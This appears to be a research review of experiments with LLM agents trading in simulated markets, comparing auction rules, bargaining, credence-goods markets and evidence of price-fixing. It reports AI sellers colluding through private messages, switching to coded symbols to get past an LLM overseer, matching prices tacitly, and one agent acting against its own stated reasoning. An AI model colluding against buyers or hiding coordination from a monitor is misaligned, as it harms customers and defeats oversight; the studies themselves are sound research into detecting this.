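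The same readiness to concede would explain why Gemini did best at bargaining. It realised 81% of the maximum surplus, close to the 84% average that would have resulted if every randomly matched pair that could gain had made a deal. Traders who named random prices but refused losses would realise about 18% under these rules, if the highest permitted ask were 100. Each pair gets only one attempt, unlike in Gode and Sunder's markets, so asking for a margin mostly prevents deals.

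Concession can't explain Gemini's poor result in the double auction, where each agent acted once per period, in random order. If its agents had offered their full limits and taken any profitable offer they saw, they would have realised at least 71% of the surplus, whatever the order. They must have held out for better prices than their limits, or passed up profitable offers. Chupilkin found that agents across all the models asked for larger margins in the double auction than in the call market. So the rules changed how the agents behaved, as well as how the market turned their offers into trades.

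Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like the opposite sort of trader. It did best in the double auction, the only one of the five institutions where any agent could accept an offer instead of making one, and worst at bargaining. A trader that seeks a large margin in its own offers but accepts reasonable offers from others would show this pattern. Chupilkin doesn't report margins for each model, so this explanation is a guess.

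*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied markets that match people to jobs or schools without prices. Here too, centralised rules generally produced more efficient and more stable matches than free negotiation between the agents. In two of the mechanisms, the agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments. One of those two can reward lying, and a third mechanism, where truthful reporting is always the best strategy, did not always produce more of it. The agents' honesty therefore doesn't seem to come from working out their incentives.

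### Why did the traders who set prices earn less?

Buyers got 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. If the three efficient trades all took place at the competitive midpoint of 67.50, buyers would get 48%. In Chupilkin's interpretation, the side that posts prices makes its offers attractive enough to be accepted, and so gives the gains to the side that responds.

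Accommodation could explain that result, but so could self-interest, because of a detail in the rules. When sellers posted prices, buyers chose among them simultaneously, and if several chose the same seller, only one got the unit. If every buyer chooses the lowest ask, only one seller makes a sale, so each has to undercut all the others. The seller with a cost of 30 can win by asking just under 45, his closest rival's cost. If the buyer with a value of 100 gets the unit, she keeps about 79% of the surplus. When buyers post, she can win by bidding just over 90, her closest rival's value. If the seller with a cost of 30 takes her bid, she keeps about 14%.

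Both figures are close to what happened. Agents also made about half the efficient number of trades, which suggests that they often chose the same offer. In EconPort's version of the posted-offer market, by contrast, people shop one at a time, so the second-cheapest seller can still find a customer. Human posted-offer markets tend to have higher prices than double auctions, the reverse of Chupilkin's result. Letting the AI buyers shop one at a time would show whether his sellers were generous or competing for a single sale.

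### How much comes from the rules and how much from the models?

In the table above, differences between rules, averaged across models, account for 32% of the variance in the twenty figures for individual models. Differences between models, averaged across rules, account for 22%. The remaining 46% comes from the interaction between rules and models, meaning that some models do unusually well or badly under particular rules.

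Nearly all of the interaction comes from Gemini. Without Gemini, the rules account for 59% of the variance, the models for 33% and the interaction for 8%. Adding the average effect of the rules to the average effect of the model would predict efficiency fairly well for the other three models, but very badly for Gemini. This could not have been known from Gemini's results in the call market alone.

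These percentages depend on which rules and models Chupilkin chose. All four models are older, and they traded with one set of values and costs. Still, the choice of trading rules changed every model's efficiency by at least 38 percentage points. The best and worst models were 54 points apart in the double auction but only 20 points apart under posted offers, so a company has more reason to worry about which model it uses in a double auction than in a posted-offer market.

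### When exact information stops trades

Market rules also include what traders are allowed to see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that in simulated markets where AI sellers post prices, welfare depended on what traders could see as closely as prices did. In Erdogan and colleagues' sealed auction, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost about a third of their gains when traders knew everyone's exact limits instead of just their ranks, because buyers and sellers both demanded more.

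Exact information did more harm in markets where the last pair that should trade had a large surplus to divide. Erdogan and colleagues sorted their 30 markets by this surplus. When it was between 35 and 50, exact information reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. When it was between 2 and 8, several models completed more trades with exact information. A likely reason is that the competitive price range can never be wider than this surplus. Traders with exact information can work out roughly what the price should be when the range is narrow, but when it is wide they can see how much they could demand.

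The pricing rule may have made this worse. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its own bid and ask, so every trader could get a better price by bidding lower or asking higher. In a call market with a single price, only the traders near the margin can affect the price. A single price might therefore have preserved some of the lost trades, but Erdogan and colleagues didn't test one.

When one model played the buyers and another the sellers, all six combinations tested still did worse with exact information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. So the losses weren't caused by models trading with copies of themselves.

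People did better than the AI agents with complete information in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiments, where prices still reached the competitive level. But they traded in a continuous auction that ran for several periods. A seller who asked for too much could see that nobody was buying and lower his price, whereas each AI agent could make only one sealed offer. The difference may therefore be due to the rules rather than the traders. A fairer comparison would put people in the sealed auction or the models in a continuous one.

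### The same agent as proposer and responder

Erdogan and colleagues also had the models bargain in pairs over a single item, with limits of two, four or six messages. The last message had to be an acceptance or a rejection, so a two-message negotiation was an ultimatum game. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their own payoff and told them there was no reward for fairness or agreement.

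The table shows the average share of the gain that GPT-5.1 sellers received when they made a deal. In the condition with less information, the agents knew that a profitable price existed but did not know the other side's limit.

| Messages and information | Seller moves first | Buyer moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages, limits hidden | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Two messages, limits known | 97.3% | 0.4% |
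| Six messages, limits known | 74.5% | 32.6% |

With two messages and known limits, GPT-5.1 took nearly everything as the proposer and settled for almost nothing as the responder. Someone who saw it only as a responder would call it extremely accommodating, though a purely selfish responder would also accept any gain. People shared much more evenly in the ultimatum games of Roth and colleagues. More messages let the responder make a counteroffer, which made the split much less lopsided. Grok 4.7 was an exception. With six messages, its sellers still got 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second.

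Exact information about limits often led to more deals in bargaining but prevented them in the auction. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 93.3% of negotiations when limits were known and 70% when they weren't. The responder in bargaining sees the offer before deciding whether to take it, whereas both sides in the sealed auction make demands without seeing the other's, and the trade fails if both demand too much.

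In 13 of 180 negotiations where the other side's limit was hidden, the software's ban on losses also stopped Claude Sonnet 5 from accepting a deal that would have left it worse off. In 11 of those cases, its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. One buyer with a value of 41.40 calculated that it would lose 13.60 at a price of 55, wrote "reject instead", and then tried to accept.

Exact information can be valuable if it goes to someone other than the traders. In a third setting, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. When they negotiated directly, the four models tested produced larger total gains if they knew only which good the other side preferred than if they knew its exact values. Erdogan and colleagues then added a mediator, another copy of the same model, which proposed a trade that both sides had to accept. The mediator came close to the largest possible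 total gain when it knew the exact values. But it was told to maximise the total gain, whereas the negotiators were told to maximise their own, so the two setups differed in goals as well as rules.

### Changing the motives and the rules together

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) varied both in one experiment. They studied credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers in each market.

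Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth $10 to her. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems. An expensive one cost him $6 and solved both kinds. The seller posted a price for each treatment and then learned which problem each buyer had. A buyer could stay out of the market and keep $1.60.

Without further rules, a dishonest seller could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub tested three remedies:

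- With verifiability, the seller had to charge the price of the treatment he actually provided.
- With liability, he had to solve the buyer's problem.
- With reputation, a buyer could recognise the sellers she had dealt with before.

They also varied the sellers' motives. Some had no stated aim, and others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff.

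When sellers and buyers met only once and there were no special rules, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those maximising the total payoff. Under a liability rule, all the buyers entered the market whatever the sellers' motives. Selfish sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, motives affected outcomes far more than rules did. The table shows efficiency, which is the total gain from trading as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

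| Rules | No stated aim | Own payoff | Fairness | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 50% | 89% | 87% |
| Reputation | 78% | 19% | 85% | 85% |
| Verifiability | 9% | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 50% | 35% | 83% | 84% |

Splitting the variance as before gives 74% to the motives, 7% to the rules and 19% to the interaction. The apparent contrast with Chupilkin's result may partly reflect the experiment's design. Erlei and Meub left liability out of the longer markets because it had already solved the problem in the short ones, and including it would have raised the share due to the rules. The motives were also blunt instructions to a single model, and these probably differ more from each other than the dispositions of two commercial models do.

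The rules that failed, verifiability and reputation, both give buyers information but leave the seller free to provide the wrong treatment, so they work only if buyers use what they learn. Liability instead removes the harmful option. Like liability, the ban on losses and the sorting in a call market work even if traders don't understand them.

### Why buyers didn't use the information

Under verifiability, a careful buyer can predict what a selfish seller will do by comparing his profit on the two treatments. If he charges $3 for the cheap one and $7 for the expensive one, he earns $1 either way and has no reason to cheat, so she can expect to gain $5 on average. If he charges $3 and $5, he would lose $1 on the expensive treatment, so he will give everyone the cheap one. That leaves half the problems unsolved and lowers her average gain to $2.

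The second set of prices is close to what self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers charged after several rounds. Entering was slightly better for buyers, since $2 is more than $1.60, but the market produced only about half of the possible income. In the single-round markets, self-interested sellers charged $5 and $9 on average. Those prices gave them the same profit on both treatments, which should have reassured buyers, but every buyer stayed away. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

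Verifiability worked better for people. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same design, it raised efficiency from 13% to 34% without reputation, and from 14% to 46% with it. For GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated aim, it lowered efficiency in both cases. (The levels aren't directly comparable, because human sellers also received $1.60 when they had no customers, which leaves less room for a gain.)

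Among sellers who had any customers, the average human served about 1.5, while the average AI usually served about three. AI buyers tended to choose the seller with the lowest price, which pushed prices down but didn't make sellers honest.

Efficiency can be high at prices no business could sustain, as it was when sellers cared about the total payoff. Without verifiability, buyers paid these sellers an average of $3.42, but treating everybody honestly costs an average of $4. Each seller lost between 80 cents and $1.10 per round. Under verifiability, they made a small profit.

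Fair-minded sellers earned more than self-interested ones. Under verifiability, they made 85 cents per round rather than 54 cents without reputation, and $1.15 rather than 85 cents with it. Agents that care about their customers can therefore earn more for their principals than selfish agents do, at least when all the sellers in a market share the same motive, as all four did here. The experiment doesn't show that one firm would gain by making its agent fairer while its rivals stayed selfish.

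### Search results and the first offer

Traders also have to find someone to trade with, but most of these experiments do that for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, and AI agents also represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as live music, and got no value from an order that was missing even one of them. The customer's assistant had to search, ask questions and pay for one of the offers it received.

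When the market gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own queries for an ordinary text search. The agents and customers were the same in both cases, so the gap came from the worse search system.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

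Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led assistants into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which then made early offers. Those early offers had an advantage because every model strongly favoured the first offer. In a test with three offers, models picked the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely picked the third. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for the first offer in the test with contractors, where it picked the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

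These percentages don't show how much customers lost. In a companion test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of offers, taking the first one cost the customer nothing and saved time. Taking the first offer becomes expensive when offers differ. In the eight-trader market, buyer 10 would pay seller 9 9.50 if seller 9 answered first, even though three other sellers could supply the unit for much less. If all buyers take the first offer, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by cutting their prices.

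GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem in Struski and colleagues' double auction, where taking the first profitable offer would have helped the market trade. Whether haste or patience does more harm therefore depends on how good the early offers are and how long the market stays open.

Later studies found that the order in which agents see options still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly favor the option they see first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, treats a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model has shown that it isn't simply taking the first option.

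The bias may depend on how the information arrives. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on questions with conflicting evidence. When the models had to search, the order of the results affected nine of them, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When they received all the documents in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one. The two conditions differed in more than timing, and the models were weighing evidence, not buying anything. A marketplace could still try holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the buyer's agent together, which would also remove the advantage of answering first.

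## Do AI traders collude, and can collusion be told apart from poor convergence?

Showing a buyer all the offers at once helps her only if the sellers are competing with each other. A seller who concedes to buyers earns less, but when sellers avoid undercutting each other, buyers pay more, as they did when three sellers in the eight-trader market held out for 7.50.

To profit from fixing prices, sellers have to agree on a price, stick to it, find buyers who will pay it, and earn more than they would by competing. Experiments with people suggest that a market's rules affect how easily sellers stick to the agreed price.

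### How well do people fix prices?

Isaac and Plott (1981), in *The Opportunity for Conspiracy in Restraint of Trade*, gave sellers in a double auction a chance to conspire. Isaac, Ramey and Williams (1984), in *The effects of market organization on conspiracies in restraint of trade*, did the same and added posted-offer markets for comparison. Between trading periods, four sellers in Arizona left their terminals and talked for four minutes, without the knowledge of four buyers in Indiana. The sellers could discuss prices, but not their costs or payments to each other.

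Six of the posted-offer sessions allowed such talks. One ended at the monopoly price, which gives sellers the largest total profit, and four ended between the monopoly and competitive prices. In the most successful session, the sellers charged the monopoly price in six of the last seven periods. That price left one seller without a sale, so they took turns posting a higher price and selling nothing. In the sixth session, the sellers also agreed on a price, but it happened to be the competitive one.

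Sellers did less well in the four double auctions than in the posted-offer conspiracies. Prices were significantly lower, and buyers bought more units. In three of the four auctions, prices still ended above the competitive range, but well below the monopoly level.

Isaac and colleagues think posted offers help conspirators because nobody can change a price during the period, so sellers are less tempted to cheat. If sellers 2, 4 and 5 agree on 7.50 in a double auction, seller 5 can still sell to buyer 7 for less late in the period. Buyers 10 and 8 would see that price and might wait for a lower one in the next period.

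### Do AI sellers use a private channel to collude?

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave language models a similar opportunity. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In most sessions, a seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions asked agents to maximise their company's profit and didn't suggest using the messages to collude. In early trials, the first offers could influence a whole session, so every market opened with random bids of $80–85 and asks of $95–100.

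The table shows the results when GPT-4.1 played every trader. The last column is a rough estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
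| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the average price was $2.81 higher and the sellers' asks became more alike over time. The sellers' private reasoning also showed significantly more signs of coordination when scored by a second model. Sellers without messages showed some of these signs too, but their average ask was no longer above $90 after about ten rounds.

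But the sellers who could talk earned less, apparently because they sold about half as many lots. Buyers lost even more, with total gains falling from roughly $980 to $410. These differences are tentative because each kind of market ran for only ten sessions and the margins of error for price and profit overlap.

In the market Agrawal and colleagues study, every price from $80 to $100 is competitive, because buyers want five lots at any price up to $100 and sellers will supply five at any price from $80. The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a possible sign of collusion, but $90 is just the price at which the two sides split the gain evenly. Every round also has enough buyers for every seller, so sellers have little need to take customers from each other. An average price of $96 could therefore come from hard bargaining with buyers rather than collusion.

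Pressure on the sellers makes this explanation more likely. The chief executive told each one in a message that a scoring system tracked the average price of its completed trades, and that the seller would be "decommissioned" if its margins weren't healthy. A seller that believes this has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues accept that these sellers may have been reluctant to cut prices even if they weren't colluding.

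The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages. Once it found strong evidence of collusion, it limited every message to five characters. Some sellers then sent a tilde, which could mean "keep prices the same", or a downward arrow, which could mean "lower them". The overseer reduced prices when it was the only outside influence, but made almost no difference when the boss also applied pressure.

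People can also respond differently to the same threat. *Antitrust* (Wellford, 1993), a survey by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, describes an experiment in which undergraduates and prisoners were about equally likely to conspire. When the experimenter added a random fine, the students focused on its size and the prisoners on the low chance of getting caught.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing than GPT-4.1 to compromise with buyers. When the buyers were a mix of both models, Claude sellers got an average of $88.63 and GPT-4.1 sellers got $91.44. Groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers got $89.37 and had the highest total profit of the three seller groups, though again the margins of error overlap.

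### Messages that look like price-fixing

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compared thirteen models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers traded in a sealed-bid auction for eight rounds. They could message each other, but the prompts gave them no reason to. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored how illegal the conduct in each game was, out of 10. The table shows how often each model's games scored 7 or more.

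| Model | Share of games | Model | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | | |

Some of the messages are hard to read as anything but collusion. Grok 4 proposed that sellers take turns, as the most successful human cartel did, and Claude Sonnet 4 told other sellers that they had "pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83".

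The scores are less reliable than the messages. The model that assigned them was also one of the models being tested, and it seems to have used a broad definition of collusion. It gave 10 out of 10 to a DeepSeek R1 seller that had proposed a minimum price of 66 when its cost was 65. It gave 9 to a Claude Opus 4 seller that couldn't message other sellers at all, but had arranged with a buyer to trade at 52. A buyer and a seller who settle a price between themselves are bargaining, even if they are getting around the auction's rules. The study also doesn't report competitive prices, so we can't tell how much the agreements cost buyers.

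Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market, in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed by setting prices. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

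Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion too, but sellers with identical costs may also charge the same price when they compete. How far the price was above cost matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Copies of a model may also match each other because they reason alike. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. But reasoning alike doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, all the agents betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk to each other.

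Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues had language models decide how much of several goods to produce, and the models divided the goods between them. Suppose two firms can each make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms sell both goods, and each chooses its best quantity given the other's, the price is 4 and each firm earns 32. If each firm sells only one of the goods, the price rises to 6 and each earns 36. But specialising alone doesn't prove collusion, because competing firms may also specialise if each can make a different good more cheaply.

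### High prices without any messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents that could not communicate set prices for similar products over 300 periods. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for later periods. Each was told its own cost, but not how demand worked or that its rival was a computer.

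If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's sales are

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

and each unit costs 1. Two firms that each maximise their current profit, given the other's price, will charge 1.47 and earn about 22 each. (This is above cost because some customers prefer one product to the other.) A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each.

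At 1.92, each firm is tempted to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66 and the other doesn't react, the first earns about 41 and the second about 20. But if both then charge 1.47 for even one period, the firm that cut first loses more than it gained. A firm that expects retaliation may therefore keep its price high without any agreement.

Both versions of the instructions led to prices above 1.47. The version that told the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" produced an average price of 1.69. The version that told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability" produced significantly higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

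The second version told the agents only what they already knew. When Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would typically sell more, agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Neves and Bussmann (2026), researchers at Brazil's competition authority, found that even whether the prompts were in English or Portuguese affected the outcome in simulated markets with two sellers.

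When agents with different instructions faced each other, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm can therefore lose money if its agent competes less aggressively than its rival's.

GPT-5.2 still charged high prices when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and each firm earned about 27. They had also found a similar effect among GPT-4 buyers in sealed-bid auctions, where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. The winning bid averaged about 77% of the item's value when the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and about 99% when they pointed out that higher bids are more likely to win.

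### Were the agents afraid of a price war?

The GPT-4 agents sometimes warned against price wars in their notes. To test whether these warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues returned a market to an earlier period, replaced one agent's plans with a warning, and let it choose a price again. The warning raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92. Plans to undercut the rival lowered prices by almost the same amount. The agents' plans therefore affect their prices, but a single warning accounts for only a small part of the gap.

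The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. With the first version of the instructions, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period. With the second version, the other agent cut its price by only about 0.002. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

But an agent that isn't trying to punish its rival may also follow a price cut, because the rival's lower price makes the agent's own high price less profitable. Under the demand formula, if one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.82, the other's most profitable price in that period falls by about 0.04. The agents responded less than this, so the pattern alone isn't good evidence of punishment. They might still react much more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the ordinary changes in these markets.

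Another result makes a deliberate strategy less likely. The threat of future retaliation should matter less to a seller who prefers profits now, and earlier experiments found this effect in people. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have made the agents think about it more.

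### What price would the models reach without colluding?

Struski and colleagues object that a high price is evidence of collusion only if the same models would otherwise have reached the competitive price. In their double auctions, agents couldn't exchange messages and nothing in the prompt suggested collusion, yet GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above the competitive level in all five rounds.

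One-cent undercutting is also ambiguous evidence of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller who lowers its ask by one cent while the market is stuck may be signalling a wish to cooperate. But in Struski and colleagues' markets, GPT-5.4's buyers moved in one-cent steps as well as its sellers, and its average price was often below the competitive level. The agents may instead be copying the offers they can see, or trying to give up as little profit as possible.

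High prices don't prove that human traders are colluding either. Market power kept prices away from the competitive level in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment, and the sellers in Smith's fourth market kept the price up without talking privately.

Poor convergence is a stronger objection to studies that report only a price level than to Agrawal and colleagues' comparison between sellers with and without messages. The same model played both kinds of seller, and poor convergence alone doesn't explain why messages would raise the price. But even without messages, the agents completed only about half of the possible trades, so collusion shouldn't be blamed for all the lost surplus.

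Fish and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent a market to itself, and it found nearly the most profitable price within 100 periods. So the agent can learn from sales and profits, and its high prices against a rival probably aren't due to being generally unable to find a good price. The test doesn't show what the agent would charge against a rival if it ignored that rival's profits and reactions.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use it for any high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design, whatever the cause. Rogelberg (2025), reporting for Fortune on AI trading bots that fixed prices in simulated markets, described AI as both smart and stupid enough to do so. A regulator should care about the cause, even if a buyer who pays too much may not, because banning private messages could break up an agreement but wouldn't help if sellers are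 just slow to lower their prices.

### What would count as evidence?

The clearest evidence would be an agreement between sellers, followed by higher prices than the same sellers reach when they can't make agreements. An agreement alone isn't enough, because the human sellers who agreed to fix a price fixed it at the competitive level. An agent's statements about collusion are also poor evidence. Neves and Bussmann found that agents allowed to communicate mimicked concerns about collusion. When asked in 2024 whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, ChatGPT said it wouldn't, although GPT-4 agents had already charged high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

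| Study | Price to compare with | Market without messages | Stated agreements | Response to price cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Any price from $80 to $100 is competitive | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | None given | Only messages between sellers removed | Yes | Not measured |
| Anthropic | None given | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
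| Fish and colleagues | 1.47 | Yes, in every run | Impossible | Measured, but weak |

None of these studies both documents a stated agreement and clearly measures how far it moved the price from the competitive level. Adding a sixth seller to Agrawal and colleagues' market would help. With six sellers and five buyers, the competitive price would be $80, and each seller would have to undercut someone to be sure of a sale. If sellers reached $84 without messages and $92 with them, the first $4 above $80 would be a sign of poor convergence and the other $8 would be the effect of the messages.

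Another useful test would be to let only the buyers exchange messages. If sellers use messages to collude, buyers should be able to use them to bring prices down. If the price rises whichever side exchanges messages, collusion between sellers can't be the whole explanation.

To test for retaliation, researchers could force one agent to cut its price sharply and compare its rival's response with the rival's most profitable price for that period. If the rival priced well below that level and then gradually returned to the old price, that would look like punishment. Fish and colleagues can already return a market to an earlier point, so they could run it once with the forced cut and once without. They could also give each agent a new rival every period and tell the agent so, which would remove the threat of later retaliation. If prices still stayed high, they would need another explanation.

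### Does the double auction still make price-fixing difficult?

These experiments don't yet settle the question, because neither of the AI auctions lets sellers cheat on a price agreement the way human sellers could. Agrawal and colleagues call their market a continuous double auction, but it matches offers only at the end of each round. A seller names one ask per round and can't lower it when a rival makes a sale. Isaac and colleagues think that being unable to change prices during a round helped human conspirators. Sellers in the sealed-bid auction on LessWrong can't change their prices during a round either.

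In a truly continuous market, some models might be less likely than people to break a price agreement. A seller as slow to accept bids as GPT-5.4 might turn down buyer 7's late bid, which would protect its rivals' price whether or not it cares about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers more readily, so it might break an agreement sooner. Sellers using different models could therefore find it harder to keep colluding, though Agrawal and colleagues' mixed groups earned at least as much as the others.

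Cheating also benefits buyers, since a seller who breaks an agreement sells them a unit they would not otherwise have bought. The AI sellers who exchanged messages seem to have kept asking high prices while losing sales, which left both sides with less. Struski and colleagues have published their market's code, so other researchers could add a private channel for sellers and test whether the sellers undercut each other when a live bid gives them the chance.
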